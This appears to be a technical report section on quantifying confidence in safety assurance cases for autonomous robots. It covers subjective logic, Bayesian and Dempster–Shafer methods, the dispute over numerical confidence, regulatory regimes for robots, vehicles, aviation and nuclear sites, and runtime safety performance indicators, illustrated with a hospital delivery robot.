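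The sensor test gives a frequency, which more trials would make more precise. But more sensor tests would not help with sub-claim 3, because they would not reveal that the lid can trap a hand. To discover that, the hospital would have to ask other experts or watch the robot at work.

### Opinions in subjective logic

A single probability doesn't show whether the evidence is mixed or missing. A sensor that detects people in 500 of 1,000 trials and a sensor that nobody has tested might both be given a 50% chance of detecting a person. *Subjective logic*, developed by the computer scientist Audun Jøsang, separates the two cases. An *opinion* about a statement consists of belief (*b*), disbelief (*d*) and uncertainty (*u*), which add up to 1, and a base rate (*a*), the probability the assessor would use without any evidence.

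Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate opinions from *r* successes and *s* failures. They first add a constant, *W*, to the number of trials. Belief is the number of successes divided by this total, disbelief is the number of failures divided by it, and uncertainty is the constant's own share of it.

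*W* determines how quickly uncertainty falls as results come in, and it is usually 2 for yes-or-no questions. For the sensor test, with 95 successes and 5 failures:

*b* = 95 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.931

*d* = 5 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.049

*u* = 2 ÷ 102 ≈ 0.020

The assessor turns an opinion back into one probability by multiplying the uncertainty *u* by the base rate *a* and adding the result to the belief *b*. The expected success rate is therefore *b* + *a* × *u*, or about 0.941 with a base rate of 0.5.

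| Successes and failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 19 and 1 | 0.864 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| 95 and 5 | 0.931 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.941 |
| 950 and 50 | 0.948 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.949 |

Each of these opinions corresponds to a *Beta distribution*, a curve that spreads probability over every possible success rate from 0 to 1. Two parameters determine its shape:

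α = *r* + *a* × *W*

β = *s* + (1 − *a*) × *W*

With no evidence, both parameters are 1 and the curve is flat. After the sensor test they are 96 and 6, and the curve has a narrow peak near 0.95. This is Bayesian inference with a flat prior, so it requires independent, representative trials, and the assessor may be unable to justify the prior.

The belief of 0.931 describes the evidence that the sensor will report the person in time after the next provoked error. It is not the confidence in sub-claim 2, which is about whether the true success rate reaches a threshold. The Beta distribution gives a probability of more than 99.99% that this rate is at least 75%. Meeting the engineering goal of 1 hazardous failure in 10,000 missions would require a rate of about 97.5%, and the probability that the rate is that high is only about 4%, so the same opinion strongly supports the 75% threshold but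 is evidence against the stricter one.

The uncertainty of 0.020 reflects only the number of trials, not their relevance. Herd and colleagues had the same problem with software that detects traffic cones. It found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of 0.0008. They did not know enough about the quality of the test data, so they added more uncertainty, using their judgment to decide how much. A proof or an expert's view provides no counts, so an assessor has to choose all the numbers.

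### Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram of uncertain statements in which arrows show what depends on what. Each statement has a table giving its probability for every combination of true and false among the statements it depends on, and software updates the probabilities throughout the network when evidence arrives. Unlike a set of separate opinions, a network can represent a common cause. For example, an error in a specification can lead programmers to write faulty software and testers to expect the faulty behaviour, so the software passes its tests.

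Someone has to fill in all the probability tables in such a network, and Bloomfield and Rushby say they made up the numbers in their example. In it, faulty software passes its tests 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if engineers start testing only after confirming that the specification is testable. Bloomfield and Rushby think networks are most useful for exploring how the answer changes with the inputs.

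*Dempster–Shafer theory* assigns weight to sets of possibilities as well as to single ones. If a blurred shape in the corridor could be a person or a trolley, the assessor can give weight to "person or trolley" without dividing it between the two. *Belief* in "person" is the weight on that possibility alone, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief that the shape is something else. For a yes-or-no question, this is much like an opinion without a base rate. The sensor test would give a belief of 0.931 and a plausibility of 0.951.

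The theory's standard rule for combining independent sources discards the weight on which the sources contradict each other and scales up the rest. Suppose a fault analysis gives a claim 0.70 for, 0.10 against and 0.20 undecided, and tests give it 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. Combining them gives 0.81 for the claim, more than either gives alone. Researchers have proposed many other combination rules and have not agreed on one.

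### The dispute over the numbers

Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve techniques for NASA, most of them based on Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory or opinions. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could and changed the inputs to see whether the results still made sense. For nine techniques, they found at least one case where the results did not make sense. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example that was unsuitable for variations.

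In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, a system has 21 hazards, and a technique that averages over them gives the safety claim a score of 0.801. If someone entered the wrong premises into a theorem prover, making the proof for one hazard worthless, the score would fall only to 0.765, and the argument would still pass.

They next merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, and report that the score drops to 0.079. They appear to have mistakenly divided the total by 21, although only three hazards remain. The correct average is 0.555, so the argument would still pass the acceptance test they infer for the technique. Their objection is weaker than they thought but still valid, because the score should not depend on how an analyst counts hazards.

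In an example about an airport X-ray machine, a proof gives 95% belief that the software is correct, and a failed test gives 95% disbelief. The technique combines these opinions into 49% belief, 49% disbelief and 3% uncertainty. Belief that the whole machine is safe stays at 90%, because the technique treats the software and a separate timer as alternatives. Engineers would want to know why the test failed. For example, a wrong compiler setting could make the installed program behave differently from the one they verified.

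Other results were stranger. With one technique, reducing confidence that a hazard list was complete from 99.9% to 0.1% lowered confidence in safety only from 90% to 86%. Another technique, which uses a checklist to rate hazard logs, could give top marks to a log written by one incompetent engineer and checked by another, provided the two worked independently and kept good records.

Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence for the techniques. Only two had empirical support, one from an experiment with 31 master's students and the other from a survey of 21 safety experts. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether different sound arguments about one system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

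Defenders of quantification reply that words can mislead too. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" in different ways. They also acknowledge that numbers can mislead, as with the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

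Their main reply is that assessors using Assurance 2.0 look for defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound before they calculate anything. The worthless proof would leave its sub-claim unsupported, so the assessment would stop there. A hazard list with 0.1% confidence would fail in the same way. Even if someone did the calculation, Assurance 2.0 multiplies by confidence in the side-claim, so 90% would become 0.09%, not 86%.

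Bloomfield and Rushby also choose the formula according to how the sub-claims relate to one another. These are some of their results for three sub-claims with confidence of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| Relation between the sub-claims | Formula | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 0.85 |
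| One covers everything the others cover | Highest value | 0.90 |
| Each independently supports the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

An assessor has to justify the choice of formula, because it can matter far more than the individual numbers. Averaging is legitimate when the sub-claims cover separate parts of the risk, but one weak sub-claim among many still barely changes the result, as Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge. The earlier logical check protects their method from the first counterexample.

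Their answer on counting hazards is less convincing. They call the example contrived because dividing one test campaign into ten parts would leave less confidence in each part. That is true of test data, but each of the merged hazards had its own proof. Their option of weighting each sub-claim by its share of the risk is a better solution, since merging hazards does not change their combined weight, but it requires someone to estimate the shares.

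The critique is a strong reason not to release a robot just because a formula gave a confidence of 95%. The reply shows that numbers can be useful in a smaller role, but it does not include the empirical checks that Graydon and Holloway asked for. It also depends on people correctly judging whether each claim is true, which was the original difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby note that few participants in surveys and interviews about assurance cases were enthusiastic about quantitative methods.

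One such role is deciding where to spend effort. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate overall risk by allowing for the possibility that the argument is wrong:

risk = P(argument is right) × risk if right + P(argument is wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose the hospital is 88% confident in its argument. If the argument is right and the wrapper stops 95% of errors, the robot has 0.2 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions. If the argument is wrong, assume the robot has 4, as it would without the wrapper. The expected rate is 0.88 × 0.2 + 0.12 × 4, or about 0.66 per 1,000, and almost three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Halving that doubt to 6% would lower the rate to 0.43, while a wrapper that stopped every error would lower it only to 0.48. The hospital should therefore spend its next week on the hazard review behind sub-claim 3, where most of the doubt is.

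### How assurance cases go wrong

To find a gap left by an unstated assumption, a reviewer can imagine that every sub-claim is true but the top claim is false. For example, the testers might have provoked all 100 errors with an empty robot. A robot full of infusion bags takes longer to stop, and the hospital's case doesn't mention weight. If no reviewer notices the gap, the first sign of it may be an injury that the case doesn't cover.

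Putting an assumption in the wrong place can have the same effect. In the X-ray example, the completeness of the list of causes appeared as background context, so the calculation didn't include doubts about it. Zheng and colleagues similarly argue that proving a property of a component with learned behaviour gives practical assurance only when engineers connect that property to the requirements of the whole system and to assumptions about its surroundings.

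A reader can spot evidence for an older version by comparing the version in the test report with the version in the top claim, if both documents record it. Otherwise the case looks the same as before the update. Yan and colleagues explain that engineers often run formal checks separately from writing the assurance case, so changing the software does not automatically trigger a new check. The tool that Abeywickrama and colleagues built for the nuclear robot rewrites the argument when its PRISM results change, but engineers still have to link the FDR4 results by hand, so those are more likely to go out of date.

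The supplier writes the case and wants the robot approved, so it may look only for evidence that supports the conclusion. Typical signs are a record with no failed tests, a threshold chosen after the results came in, and few or no defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) recommends actively searching for defeaters to counter this bias. An earlier manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), proposes that confidence should depend on the number and seriousness of the defeaters that assessors have dealt with. A supplier could inflate the number with trivial doubts, so a certifier should also check who raised the defeaters and whether any led to a change in the robot or the argument.

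## What regulators and certifiers ask for

A certifier compares the hospital robot's assurance case with requirements from laws, standards and guidance. Laws bind everyone who sells the robot. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract relies on them. Guidance explains what a regulator expects to see, and applicants can usually propose another way of meeting the same requirement. Someone building a trustworthiness model will want to know whether each set of rules defines trustworthiness, whether it sets a numerical requirement, what evidence it accepts and what the supplier has to keep doing after approval.

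### Machinery law and the hospital robot

In the EU, a delivery robot normally counts as machinery. From 20 January 2027 it will come under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive. The regulation requires the manufacturer to assess the risks, reduce them, and document how the machine meets a list of essential health and safety requirements. It doesn't define trustworthiness or set a maximum injury rate.

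For many machines, the manufacturer can do this assessment alone. An outside body has to take part if a safety function depends on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers an obstacle detector that keeps learning on the wards, but it is less clear whether it covers a network that the supplier trained once and then froze.

The regulation also requires autonomous machines to record data about their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. A log of safety software versions has to remain available for five years after each upload. The hospital could use both records alongside its own count of missions.

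The EU's AI Act has further requirements for AI that it classes as high-risk. One of the Act's aims is to promote trustworthy AI, though its list of definitions doesn't include trustworthiness. It requires high-risk AI to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't set a number, and the provider has to declare what that level is.

Lawmakers originally intended these requirements to apply directly to AI in machines. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved machinery to a separate regime. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026), the new requirements must cover risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

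EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for an AI safety component and the complete machine. It adds that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

The same amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide whether AI counts as high-risk. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that only chooses the quickest route to a ward would not qualify. Although the hospital robot's navigation software isn't meant to protect anyone, it would probably qualify because its errors can injure a patient.

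### The AI Act's dates and standards

For AI outside machinery, the high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's overview, gives medical devices as an example of the second group. The duties were delayed mainly because the standards that companies need to show compliance were not ready.

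European standards bodies write *harmonised standards* to support particular laws. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how these standards gain legal effect. The Commission checks a finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers.

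In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first standard for the AI Act, which covers quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it takes legal effect. The other standards most relevant to a robot were drafts for comment in May. They cover risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026), cybersecurity (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*) and logging (iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*).

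| Standard | Subject | State |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft for comment, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft for comment, May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft for comment, May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |

The first standard to gain legal effect therefore covers how the supplier runs its organisation. A supplier could follow it perfectly and still build a robot that has more than 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions. Compliance is better evidence about the supplier's integrity, which some definitions of trustworthiness include, than about the robot.

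Machine makers can use these standards too. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the rule that, until machinery has its own AI standards, machinery that meets the AI Act's standards is also presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements.

### Standards for robots

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, is the main safety standard for industrial robots such as factory arms. Unlike the laws above, it sets numerical requirements. The revision incorporated limits from a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, on how much force and pressure a robot may apply when it touches a person. The standard also specifies how reliable safety functions such as emergency stops must be. A common requirement is "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

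That figure covers failures in the system that carries out the stop, such as a relay that sticks, but not how often a working sensor fails to recognise a person. In the hospital's sensor test, the robot did not stop in time after 5 of 100 provoked errors, yet its stopping circuit could still meet level d.

ISO 10218 isn't a good fit for a robot that drives through corridors. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, is closer, but it is meant for factories and warehouses. It refers readers to ISO 13482, on personal care robots, for public areas. The hospital's supplier would probably have to combine requirements from both and explain the choice to its assessor.

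Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it makes a humanoid robot that balances on two legs fall over, possibly onto someone. A safety wrapper for such a robot has to bring it into a stable position before cutting the power, so the robot needs power and working joints during an emergency. In 2025 an ISO working group began drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance.

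### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in organising its rules around trustworthiness. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) divides AI trustworthiness into four themes:

- **AI assurance:** evidence that the system does its job safely within its declared operating domain, including evidence about the quality of its training data.
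- **Transparency and explainability:** what users and authorities need to know about the system's purpose, limits and outputs.
- **Human oversight:** a workable role for people, with training, alerts and a way to take over. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.
- **Ethics and societal acceptance:** fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence.

EASA also has four levels of AI, from 0 to 3, but these describe the human role rather than how trustworthy the system is. At level 1 the AI assists someone, at level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. A drone that carried medicines between hospitals without a pilot watching would be at level 3.

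The four themes come with no numerical threshold, but under EASA's existing guidance for large aeroplanes, a failure that would cause a catastrophe should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this from flight experience alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure, by the zero-failure calculation used for the hospital robot.

Aircraft engineers calculate how often hardware will fail from the failure rates of its components. They don't assign failure rates to software errors, but they have to develop and check software more rigorously when an error would have more serious consequences. This approach depends on tracing each piece of software to a written requirement, which is hard for a neural network that learned from examples. EASA's 2024 concept paper proposes "learning assurance" to fill this gap, with checks on the data, the training process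 and the finished model.

None of this AI guidance is a finished set of rules. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA's explanation that a second proposal will connect this general framework to existing aviation regulations. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned it for 2026.

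The third issue of the concept paper extends the guidance to level 3 and to systems that learn by trial and error. EASA (2026) published it as a draft in June and took comments until 12 August. EASA's September paper describes the 2025 document as a proposal and doesn't mention a second proposal. An applicant in December 2026 should treat the framework as a good indication of what EASA will ask for, and agree the actual requirements with EASA for each project.

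### Road vehicles

Four documents dominate the discussion of self-driving safety, and none of them is law. Salako and Muhammad summarise how they divide the work:

| Document | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems, including software |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from systems that work as designed but aren't good enough |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety arguments for AI in vehicles, extending the two standards above |
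| UL 4600 | How to structure and examine the evidence for an autonomous vehicle's safety |

ISO 26262 applies when a camera stops working because rain gets into it, while ISO 21448 applies when the camera works but its software can't recognise a pedestrian through the rain.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation occurs and how easily someone could control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D, which sets how rigorously they have to develop and test the parts involved. At level D, the standard gives a target of fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. It gives no target failure rate for software. ISO 21448 leaves developers to set and justify their own acceptance criteria, and UL 4600 lets them choose their safety targets.

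In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first worldwide rules for approving fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and credible test methods. It must also show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. After approval, it must monitor the vehicles' performance continuously and report on it.

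The website GlobalAutoRegs lists the main text as UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month. But the treaty behind UN vehicle regulations normally gives countries six months to object, so early 2027 is more likely.

Regulation 185 relies less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. In minutes that GlobalAutoRegs published, a co-chair of the drafting group said the drafts depended more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. This gives manufacturers freedom to deal with situations that no test track includes, but two approval authorities could reach different verdicts on the same evidence.

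The standard of a competent and careful human driver leaves much room for interpretation. Crash statistics include drunk, tired and careless drivers, so a car that beats the average may still fall short of that standard. A proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply it, with allowance for national differences. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which would be strong evidence in such an explanation, but Waymo would still have to estimate how much safer a competent and careful driver is than the average one.

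The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closer to setting a number. It requires manufacturers to show that their systems are free of unreasonable safety risks, and suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, though manufacturers may justify others. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this criterion would take about 30 million hours without a death. RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would need 34 years to log those hours. Any realistic application for approval therefore has to combine driving data with simulation, track tests and an argument about the design.

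The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also uses careful and competent human drivers as its standard. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and some states, including California, require permits for driverless services. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative at the UN forum described a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but has more detailed provisions.

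Small delivery robots that travel on pavements don't fit existing vehicle categories well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, UN experts concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need a new category in future.

### Nuclear sites

In 2024 the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators jointly published principles for AI. They advise matching the amount of scrutiny to how much autonomy the AI has and how serious its failure would be, so a robot that only photographs gauges needs less evidence than one that opens valves. The principles are guidance, and they do not define trustworthiness as a set of measurable attributes or set a failure rate.

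Abeywickrama and colleagues use the principles as a guide to good practice in modular design, risk management, security and continuous oversight. The separate safety wrapper on their inspection robot is an example of modular design. Existing licensing rules still apply. In the UK, for example, the operator of a nuclear site needs a safety case and must control modifications according to their importance for safety.

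### Approving a robot that will change

An approval normally applies to a particular design, and the supplier of the hospital robot may change that design every month. Repeating the full assessment after each change could delay urgent security fixes. If changes required no assessment, a supplier could win approval with a good version and then install a worse one.

One solution is for the regulator and manufacturer to agree on some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration allows this for medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what harm they could do. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

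European law has similar provisions. Under the AI Act, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes the provider specified in the original one. The Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which excludes changes the manufacturer planned. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. This could be the hospital, if its own technicians replaced the obstacle-detection software.

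For the hospital robot, a plan might allow the supplier to retrain the obstacle detector on new images from the wards. Each new version would have to pass the agreed tests, including tests with people lying on the floor. A higher top speed or any change to the safety wrapper would still need a full assessment.

Such a plan depends on tests that reliably catch unsafe versions. If each unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing and the supplier submits 12 of them in a year, there is a 46% chance that at least one passes. Testing every version on the same images increases the risk, because engineers gradually learn what those images contain. The supplier should keep some test material hidden from its developers and compare each version with the one originally approved.

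Another approach is to approve the supplier's update process. UN Regulation 156 requires vehicle manufacturers to manage software updates through an audited system and to identify updates that affect an approved feature. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a more detailed process for assurance cases. After each change, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for the invalid and uncertain ones. Abeywickrama's team has so far implemented only the design stage of its framework.

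Most of the regimes also rely on monitoring to find what the assessment missed, but monitoring is slow to reveal rare failures. At 1,200 missions a month, a robot exactly at the hospital's limit would have a 30% chance of a month without a hazardous failure, and a robot with twice that failure rate would have a 9% chance. One month without a hazardous failure after an update is therefore weak evidence that the new version is safe, and people may be hurt before there is enough data to be convincing. Pooling data from many hospitals would help, provided they all run the same version in similar conditions.

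Under the AI Act's transition rules, a supplier that lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the new duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design stays the same. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that a significant design change ends this exemption. A supplier might therefore put off a useful safety improvement to avoid the cost of a full assessment.

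Regulators are still working out the details. In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the European Commission promised guidelines on substantial modification, and it has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans. In May 2026, a UN working document listed by GlobalAutoRegs still included system updates, thresholds and the practicalities of monitoring among the topics for further work.

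### A single trustworthiness score

None of these regimes accepts a single trustworthiness score as grounds for approval. Some of their levels look like scores but measure other things. An automotive part developed to level D has met the strictest process requirements in ISO 26262, which apply because its failure could be especially dangerous. It may still be worse than a level B part with a less demanding function.

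A single score would have advantages. Hospitals without safety engineers could compare robots quickly. Suppliers would know what they had to achieve, and an authority that published its formula would find it harder to treat similar applicants differently. A score recalculated after each update could also alert the authority to a robot that was getting worse.

A total score isn't enough for an approval authority. If a robot that scored 92 out of 100 injures a patient, investigators need to know which requirement it failed and what evidence the authority accepted for that requirement, which the total doesn't show. An average would also let good punctuality make up for poor safety, as it did in the hospital robot's mean score.

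Car safety ratings show where a score can be useful. Euro NCAP, an independent organisation, gives new cars up to five stars. A car must reach a minimum result in each area of safety to earn a given number of stars, so excellent protection for passengers can't make up for poor protection of pedestrians. The stars don't affect whether a car is legal to sell. A similar rating for hospital robots could help buyers choose among approved robots without replacing the separate thresholds for approval.

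### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Defines trustworthiness? | Sets a number? | Main evidence | After approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law, applies from January 2027 | No | No injury rate | Risk assessment and technical documentation, with an outside assessor for some machine learning | Logs; AI monitoring and incident reports due by August 2028 |
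| EU AI Act | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 and August 2028 | No, though it is a stated aim | No, the provider declares accuracy | Risk management, data checks, documentation, quality management | Monitoring, incident reports, new assessment after substantial changes |
| ISO 10218 | Standard | No | Yes, for contact forces and safety functions | Measurements, tests and design analysis | New risk assessment after relevant changes |
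| EASA's AI framework | Proposal and guidance | Yes, through four themes | None specific to AI | Learning assurance and the aircraft safety assessment | Monitoring and control of changes |
| ISO 26262, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Standards and a specification | No | For random hardware failures, in ISO 26262 | Hazard analysis, tests, safety arguments | Monitoring in operation and control of changes |
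| UN Regulation 185 | Adopted, probably in force from early 2027 | No | No, the comparison is with a competent human driver | Audit, safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Continuous monitoring and reporting |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Law | No | Indicative: one death per 10 million hours | Safety management, documentation, tests | Monitoring and reporting |
| Joint nuclear principles | Guidance | No | No | Safety case under existing licensing rules | Continuous oversight and control of modifications |

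## Updating confidence from indicators collected in operation

Most approval rules require the supplier to keep monitoring the robot after release. Someone then has to decide what to count, how much each result should change confidence in the robot, and when a fall in confidence requires action. A *dynamic assurance case* is an assurance case connected to live data in this way.

The connection is usually a *safety performance indicator* (SPI), a measurement with a threshold that engineers attach to one claim in the case. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) adds a third part, the exposure, which is the number of missions or hours over which events are counted. For example, the limit "at most one hazardous failure" needs an exposure such as "in 1,000 missions" to be usable.

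### Choosing indicators

*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as injuries, while *leading* indicators count its precursors, such as near misses. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that lagging indicators alone do not satisfy UL 4600, the standard on safety evidence for autonomous vehicles.

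Suppose the hospital robot worsens to 1 hazardous failure per 500 missions, twice its limit. The first failure then occurs after 500 missions on average, or about 12 days, and may injure someone. It is also weak evidence that the robot has exceeded its limit, because a robot exactly at the limit has a 39% chance of at least one hazardous failure in 500 missions.

Now suppose the hospital also counts late detections, meaning missions in which the robot first reports a person less than two metres away. These normally occur in 5% of missions, and the fault that made the robot more dangerous has doubled them to 10%. The robot completes 200 missions in five days, and the hospital sets a limit of 16 late detections per 200 missions. The worsened robot has a 79% chance of exceeding this limit in its first 200 missions, while an unchanged robot has a 2.4% chance. Over the same period, the worsened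 robot has only a 33% chance of a hazardous failure.

The number of late detections is a useful indicator only if it rises when the robot becomes more dangerous. Worn brakes, for example, would make the robot more dangerous without affecting that number. UL 4600 therefore recommends comparing the harm predicted from the leading indicators with the harm that followed, and adjusting the indicators if the two differ.

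The assurance case is a good place to look for indicators, because every claim or assumption that could become false in service is a candidate. For the hospital robot, the list might begin like this:

| Part of the case | Indicator and limit | Type |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 hazardous failure per 1,000 missions | Hazardous failures: at most 1 in 1,000 missions | Lagging |
| The sensor reports people in time | Late detections: at most 16 in 200 missions | Leading |
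| At most 1 hazardous navigation error per 1,000 legs | Errors, including those the wrapper stopped: at most 8 in 1,000 missions | Leading |
| Only navigation errors can injure someone | Near misses with any other cause: none | Leading |
| The robot works mostly in quiet corridors | Missions during visiting hours: at most 14% | Leading |

The last limit follows from the failure rates of 0.5 per 1,000 missions in quiet corridors and 4 per 1,000 during visiting hours. If a share *x* of missions takes place during visiting hours, the overall rate per 1,000 missions is 0.5 + 3.5*x*, which reaches 1 when *x* is one-seventh. This indicator is also the easiest on the list to obtain, since the hospital can calculate it from the delivery schedule before anyone is in danger.

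No list of this kind is complete. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim is false if its SPI crosses the threshold, but it can also be false while the SPI stays within the threshold.

### The Fraunhofer update rule

Herd and Heinemann, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, use opinions in subjective logic to turn SPI results into confidence in a claim. For their traffic-cone detector, the method has five steps:

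1. **Start from the design-time evidence.** The test counts, 2,334 cones found and 106 missed, give a belief of 0.956 and a disbelief of 0.043. The uncertainty that the team adds by judgment makes this opinion easier for later evidence to change.
2. **Check each camera frame.** The monitor divides the number of missed cones within a set distance by the number present. If the result is 0.5 or more, the frame is a violation.
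3. **Form an opinion for every ten frames.** With one violation and nine good frames, belief in the SPI is 9 ÷ 12, disbelief is 1 ÷ 12 and uncertainty is 2 ÷ 12. The windows don't overlap.
4. **Fuse this opinion with the existing one.** The operation, called cumulative fusion, has the same effect as adding the new counts to the old ones.
5. **Apply a penalty for violations.** A second operation moves some of the belief in the claim to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the SPI, and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

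The penalty operation comes from Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, where it represents a defeater that refutes a claim. To see how strong its effect can be, suppose it moves exactly the share of belief that equals the disbelief in the SPI. One violation in ten frames then moves one-twelfth of the belief. Starting from the cone counts without the added uncertainty, this rule and an ordinary Bayesian count give very different results:

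| | Ordinary count | Count with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at the start | 95.58% | 95.58% |
| Belief after one window with one violation | 95.55% | 87.6% |
| Clean windows needed to recover | 2 | About 440 |
| Belief after 30 windows with one violation each | 95.0% | About 10% |

The penalty makes a single violation easy to see. The 10% in the last row is a warning score, which stays low for as long as violations continue. It is not the probability that the detector works, because nine frames out of ten satisfied the SPI throughout.

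Herd and Heinemann tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario the detector missed several cones, probably because others hid them. Belief in the claim fell with belief in the SPI and then recovered slowly. Both belief and uncertainty ended lower than they started. In a stretch without violations, belief rose and uncertainty fell. A short night-time drive left more uncertainty because it provided little evidence.

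These results confirm that the rule behaves as intended, with slow gains and quick losses. They do not show how often it would raise a false alarm or how many real faults it would catch. Herd and Heinemann report no field trial.

Some details of the monitor would also need to change before anyone relied on it. The claim depends on a miss rate of about 4%, but a detector that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, and confidence in it would keep rising. Frames with no cones count as successes, so driving along an empty road also increases confidence in cone detection. The fusion step adds counts of frames to counts of cones as if they were the same kind of evidence.

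### Monitoring without the right answers

The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the monitor could identify the cones the detector had missed. A deployed robot does not have this information. If the hospital robot never detects a patient, its log will not record the miss, and even the late-detection indicator covers only people the robot eventually detected.

The hospital has several partial substitutes. It can count how often the distance sensor reports an obstacle that the camera software did not, or have people check a random sample of recordings. It can also count how often the robot reports uncertainty. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception software report "unknown" or "degraded" when its operating assumptions no longer hold, instead of presenting a guess as fact. A rise in such reports would be a leading indicator, although it would not reveal errors the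 software makes with high confidence.

In *PaTAS*, Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues (2025) attach an opinion to every prediction a neural network makes, based on the reliability of the input and the training data. Their system can calculate this opinion without knowing the right answer, but they warn that it is not a probability of correctness. A belief of 0.9 means that the prediction is based on mostly reliable inputs and training, so the hospital could not take it to mean that nine out of ten detections are correct.

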